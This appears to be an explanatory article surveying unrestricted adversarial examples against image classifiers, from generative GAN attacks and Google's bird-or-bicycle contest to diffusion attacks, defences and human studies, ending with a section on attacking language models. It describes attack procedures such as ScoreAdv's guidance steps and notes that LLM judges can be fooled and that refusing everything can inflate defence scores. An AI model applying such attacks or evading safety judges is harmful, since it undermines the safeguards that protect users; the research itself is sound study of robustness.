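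Starting from a real photograph also makes realism easier. Xiao and colleagues changed 100 ImageNet-type photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel and asked workers which image in each pair looked more realistic. Workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Once trained, AdvGAN produces 1,000 images in less than a hundredth of a second, whereas Song and colleagues ran a separate search for each image.

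Within the 0.3 limit, AdvGAN reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 88.93%, so about 11% of its attacks worked. Using a GAN was therefore not enough to get close to the roughly 85% that Song and colleagues reported. Their higher rate came from removing the limit and from counting only images that had already fooled the network.

*DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016), the other work the reviewer cited, is closer to Song's paper in its aim. Some malware generates long lists of domain names, and its operators register one so that the malware can contact them. Anderson and colleagues trained a GAN to generate names that a detector would mistake for ordinary ones. In a footnote, they extended the term "adversarial examples" to artificial samples that look realistic and confuse a person, a model or both, without restricting it to small changes. They therefore published the broader idea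 two years before Song and colleagues, but without the formal definition.

In the final paper, Song and colleagues named AdvGAN and DeepDGA as the closest earlier work. They noted that AdvGAN makes norm-bounded changes, and argued that the domain names DeepDGA generates are easier to produce than images because they face fewer constraints. The reviewer raised the score slightly, but doubted that domain names were clearly easier and asked them to temper any claim to be the first to go beyond norm bounds. The labels are a firmer distinction, because every name DeepDGA produces is artificial and the detector's correct answer is therefore known in advance, while a generated picture has no guaranteed label.

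The other two reviewers disagreed about how new the work was. The first found the machine-learning methods fairly standard and thought the paper might interest security researchers more, while the third called the idea "quite novel".

### Larger images and training on the attack

The third reviewer also pointed out that all the experiments used small, simple images, and that GANs had trouble producing larger and more complex ones. The final paper kept the same three datasets. Later work extended generative attacks to larger images. Dunn and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier using BigGAN, a much larger generator, although they ran their human-labelling tests only on MNIST. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, attacked a gender classifier with generated 1024 by 1024 pixel faces.

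The same reviewer thought it more natural to train classifiers on the generated adversarial images than on PGD images. Song and colleagues didn't test this. Their conclusion attributed both kinds of attack to covariate shift, a difference in distribution between the images a classifier is trained on and those it is later given. They called for training methods that can handle it.

Later researchers ran the missing test of adversarial training, with mixed results. Dunn and colleagues found that it quickly gave an effective defence against Song and colleagues' attack. Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on that attack's images reduced accuracy on ordinary images, whereas training on images from their own, more advanced generator increased it. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) showed, on images derived from ImageNet, that the older norm-bounded attacks could still break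 a classifier trained only on changes to latent vectors. Training on both latent and pixel changes restored resistance to those attacks.

Dunn and colleagues also tested training against their own attack, which adapts the generator to each new version of the classifier. In every round they added 80,000 generated images to the training data and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. They then retrained the generator, and more than 80% of its images fooled the updated classifier. This was still true after 30 rounds.

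## From Google's 2018 contest to the work of 2026

Song and colleagues called their May 2018 draft *Generative Adversarial Examples*. In the final version they switched to "unrestricted adversarial examples" to distinguish their work more clearly from AdvGAN. They say in a footnote that another group had used the same name "concurrently". That group, Brown, Carlini and colleagues, chose it for a public contest run mainly from Google, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). The first version of the contest paper doesn't cite Song and colleagues, so there is no evidence that the contest grew out of their work. The groups did have some contact. In their final version, Song and colleagues thank Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the contest paper, for online discussions. They also cite the contest as an example of "a surge of interest in more general adversarial examples".

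### Five kinds of attacker

In July 2018, between the draft and the contest, Gilmer and colleagues criticised the field's focus on small changes. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a norm bound. They sorted attackers by what they were allowed to submit, and looked for a real system that each kind might attack.

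| Attacker's limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
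| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Song and colleagues' definition fits "non-suspicious input", since an image counts only if it looks realistic. Their search also fixes the class that people should see, which adds a content constraint. Few of the attackers in the table need to meet both constraints. A spammer's picture must deliver an advert but doesn't have to pass for a photograph, and viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping. Spam is still the best real precedent for images made from scratch, because spammers were already composing whole pictures to get past filters.

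### Bird or bicycle

Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the contest on 13 September in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, and chose the task of telling birds from bicycles, which people find very easy. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a new photograph, a 3D rendering or the output of a generative model.

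A defender's program had to label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To break it, an attacker needed one image that all the human judges, of whom there would be at least three, assigned to one class and the program assigned to the other. Attackers would have the program's code and weights, and the organisers planned to publish each week's attacks. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, though the organisers had not yet set its size.

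Under the contest's rules, one valid image was enough to break a defence, however many attempts had failed, so the problem of denominators in Song et al.'s results did not arise. But the judging was stricter than the majority vote Song et al. used, and a contest defence could abstain on any image that looked strange, whereas the classifiers they attacked had to label every image.

The organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, to stop programs from abstaining on everything. A reader on a forum asked whether defenders would then call everything outside that set ambiguous. Another reader replied that the set was private and that the organisers could run extra tests. This second reader conceded that someone who submitted a great many defences might learn enough about the hidden pictures to cheat, but argued that a program that detected tampering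 and abstained would be a fair winner. Under these rules, a very cautious program could win without recognising unusual birds any better.

The organisers began with a warm-up in which defenders faced fixed attacks: rotations and shifts, and two kinds of small pixel change. They measured accuracy at 80% coverage, so a program could skip the 20% of images it was least sure of. Google's baseline, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, scored 92.2% on the rotations and shifts but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on every listed attack. One of the pixel attacks came from a paper on which Uesato was the lead author.

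A perfect score in the warm-up could not show that a defence was robust, because the defenders knew the attacks in advance. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that an attack that ignores the defender's model always produces the same distribution of images, which the defender can train on. Brown and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately useless defence that added a little random noise to each image and reported complete confidence in its answer. One of the pixel attacks moves along the boundary between the two classes, and the noise kept shifting that boundary. The other estimates a gradient from small changes in confidence, which the defence eliminated. It therefore stopped both attacks without making the network any more robust, much like the defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken in February 2018. The name of the December 2019 entry suggests that it used adversarial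 training instead, but only the main contest could have tested it against attackers who were free to adapt.

The main contest apparently never opened, and there seems to be no public record of a launch or a winner. In their last notice, the organisers said that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch. Good First Issue's directory page, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, lists the code under Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and dates the last change to 17 September 2020.

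### From GANs to diffusion models

Meanwhile, Wang and colleagues improved the attack with AT-GAN (2019), which replaced the separate search for each image with extra training. They first trained an ordinary generator that takes a class label. They then adjusted the weights of a copy until the target classifier mislabelled its images, while keeping each image close to what the original generator made from the same latent vector. After that, the copy could turn almost any latent vector into an adversarial image without a search. In a timing test on MNIST, AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds and the older search took 2.5 minutes.

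AT-GAN succeeded 90% to 99.7% of the time on four MNIST networks trained against PGD, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for the older search. The search did better in a few other cases, including some of the networks trained on clothing pictures. Wang and colleagues called their images "non-constrained", but the second stage of training limits how far each image can differ from the original generator's version.

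Later attacks mostly replaced GANs with diffusion models, which produce better images and are easier to train. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps, so an attacker has many chances to intervene. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) used an existing diffusion model from OpenAI and did the following at each of 1,000 steps.

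1. Ask the diffusion model for a slightly cleaner image of the true class. Call it x̄.
2. Compute how x̄ should change to make the target classifier more confident in the wrong class, and move it a little in that direction:

x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log p(y_target | x̄).

3. If there is a reference photograph, blend in the parts of it that matter most to the classifier. Then go on to the next step.

Here p is the classifier's probability for the wrong class, s sets the strength of the push, and σ is the noise level, so the push weakens as the noise decreases. After the last step, the method adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process, three times in all.

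Huang and Tang tested the attack on ImageNet classes. Images made to fool ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, succeeded 97.6% of the time and fooled nine other classifiers at an average rate of 51.2%. PGD reached 94.4% and 23.8%, so the main gain over PGD was in transfer to other models. An earlier diffusion attack, AdvDiff, had already reached 49.7% on the same nine classifiers.

These rates assume that each image still shows the class the generator was asked for, which Song and colleagues had paid people to check. Huang and Tang count an image as adversarial if their generator makes it for class y and the classifier assigns it to the target class. Their definition includes no human oracle, and they use automatic scores to measure image quality in their main results. If the pushes towards the target class make the diffusion model draw that class, the image counts as a success even though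 the classifier is right. This is a real risk because Dunn and colleagues had found on MNIST that people often didn't see the class the generator was asked for, but nobody has measured it for ScoreAdv.

Work on these attacks continued through 2026. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) steers a diffusion model using only the target's outputs when queried. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser light, and a network then labels each point as road, car, building and so on. Bouras and colleagues generated whole scenes from a map of the correct labels, steering them so that the network would mislabel points. They scored networks by the overlap between predicted and correct regions. At a medium setting,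 the target network's score fell by 46.8% and a second network's fell by 40.1%.

Even before any attack, both networks did badly on generated scenes, with the target network scoring about 9 out of 100 and the second one about 19. SegPGD, a norm-bounded attack, was also stronger in the same tests. With changes of at most 0.016, it cut the two scores by 91.6% and 60.0%, and its scenes were about as close to real scans on the paper's automatic measure. The experiment shows that the method can work on LiDAR data, but not that it's the best way to attack such a system.

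### Defences that don't rely on a norm

Unlike adversarial training and certificates, purification doesn't need a limit on the attacker's changes. DiffPure, a 2022 defence, adds noise to each incoming image and lets a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. PixelDefend, an earlier defence, used much the same approach with an older generative model.

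Huang and Tang tested DiffPure and several other defences on images made against Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. DiffPure lowered PGD's success rate from 94.2% to 43.0%, but ScoreAdv's only from 93.4% to 74.7%. ScoreAdv's images already come from a diffusion model, so there may be little for a second one to remove. The missing human check matters here too, because if a picture really shows the target class, purification should not remove that object.

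Adversarial training was a better defence in these tests. ScoreAdv succeeded 57.6% of the time against an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, and 48.1% against a related network trained on attacks from several models. Against randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, twice PGD's rate. That result doesn't contradict the certificate, as was also the case with the certified MNIST networks of 2018.

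*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) also attacks adversarially trained networks, but by editing existing photographs. A language model suggests a new background, different weather or another material, and an image editor makes the change. The attacker sees only the classifier's confidence scores and may query it at most 100 times per photograph. The method had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers in the comparison, including adversarially trained Inception-v3, where the best earlier method succeeded at least 51.8% of the time. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore gave limited protection against these edits.

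### Do the images look unmodified?

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six attacks that alter existing photographs in a large human study. Three of them, SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, change colours. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, rework the image with a diffusion model. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

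The 346 participants had passed a colour-blindness test and an exercise in spotting altered pictures. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They didn't see the original next to the altered version.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images |
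|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are alike. An attack passes only if the data show that the two mean ratings are within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed. Failing doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP also fooled the classifier least often. Natural Color Fool fooled it most often and had the lowest rating from people.

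The test was demanding because the participants were looking for alterations, and the robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than their inventors had reported. By the standards of Gilmer and colleagues, many attackers wouldn't care about the result, since a picture can look edited and still show a recognisable lizard. But the result is evidence against papers' claims that the changes in such images are imperceptible.

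The study also casts doubt on automatic quality scores. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them, Natural Color Fool scored best, the reverse of the human verdict. One of the eight was closely related to FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images is from real ones. Huang and Tang used FID to support their claim of natural-looking results. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better but was still unreliable. It flagged about 89% to 95% of the altered images for four of the attacks, but 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP.

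None of this tests Song and colleagues' method. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered version of an image that the classifier had labelled correctly, and explicitly exclude images made from scratch. Their definition also excludes ordinary misclassified photographs, which the 2018 definition included. They trace some of these conditions to informal descriptions in earlier work, including the contest paper, but the contest would have accepted a new photograph of a bird.

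Other recent papers use "unrestricted" in both senses. Bouras and colleagues keep the original sense of new inputs made from scratch. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which tries to stop AI models from working out where someone took a photograph, describes unrestricted changes as "small perturbations" to the intermediate states of a diffusion model. A success rate for "unrestricted" attacks may therefore refer to new images or to edited ones, and the two need different human checks.

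### Language models

Even without the norm bound, people could still supply the right answer for an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that large language models lack even that. Their paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, and one of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini, had helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest.

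A language model has no single task. Its developers want it to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers, but people disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert may not be able to tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. The attacker's limits are also harder to set. A norm bound made sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture, so an attacker who turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog has not shown that the classifier makes mistakes. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure a change. Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defences such as certificates without a defined set of inputs.

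Results are also harder to measure. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but such judges are less accurate than people, and attackers can fool them. A defence can score well by refusing everything, so evaluators have to assess how useful the model still is. Many leading models are closed, and companies change them without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

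Rando and colleagues consider the opposite view, that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define it exactly. For scientific progress, however, they recommend studying narrow, formally defined problems, and they take norm-bounded attacks on images as the example to follow. They consider resistance to these attacks necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and note that it remains an open problem after a decade of research.
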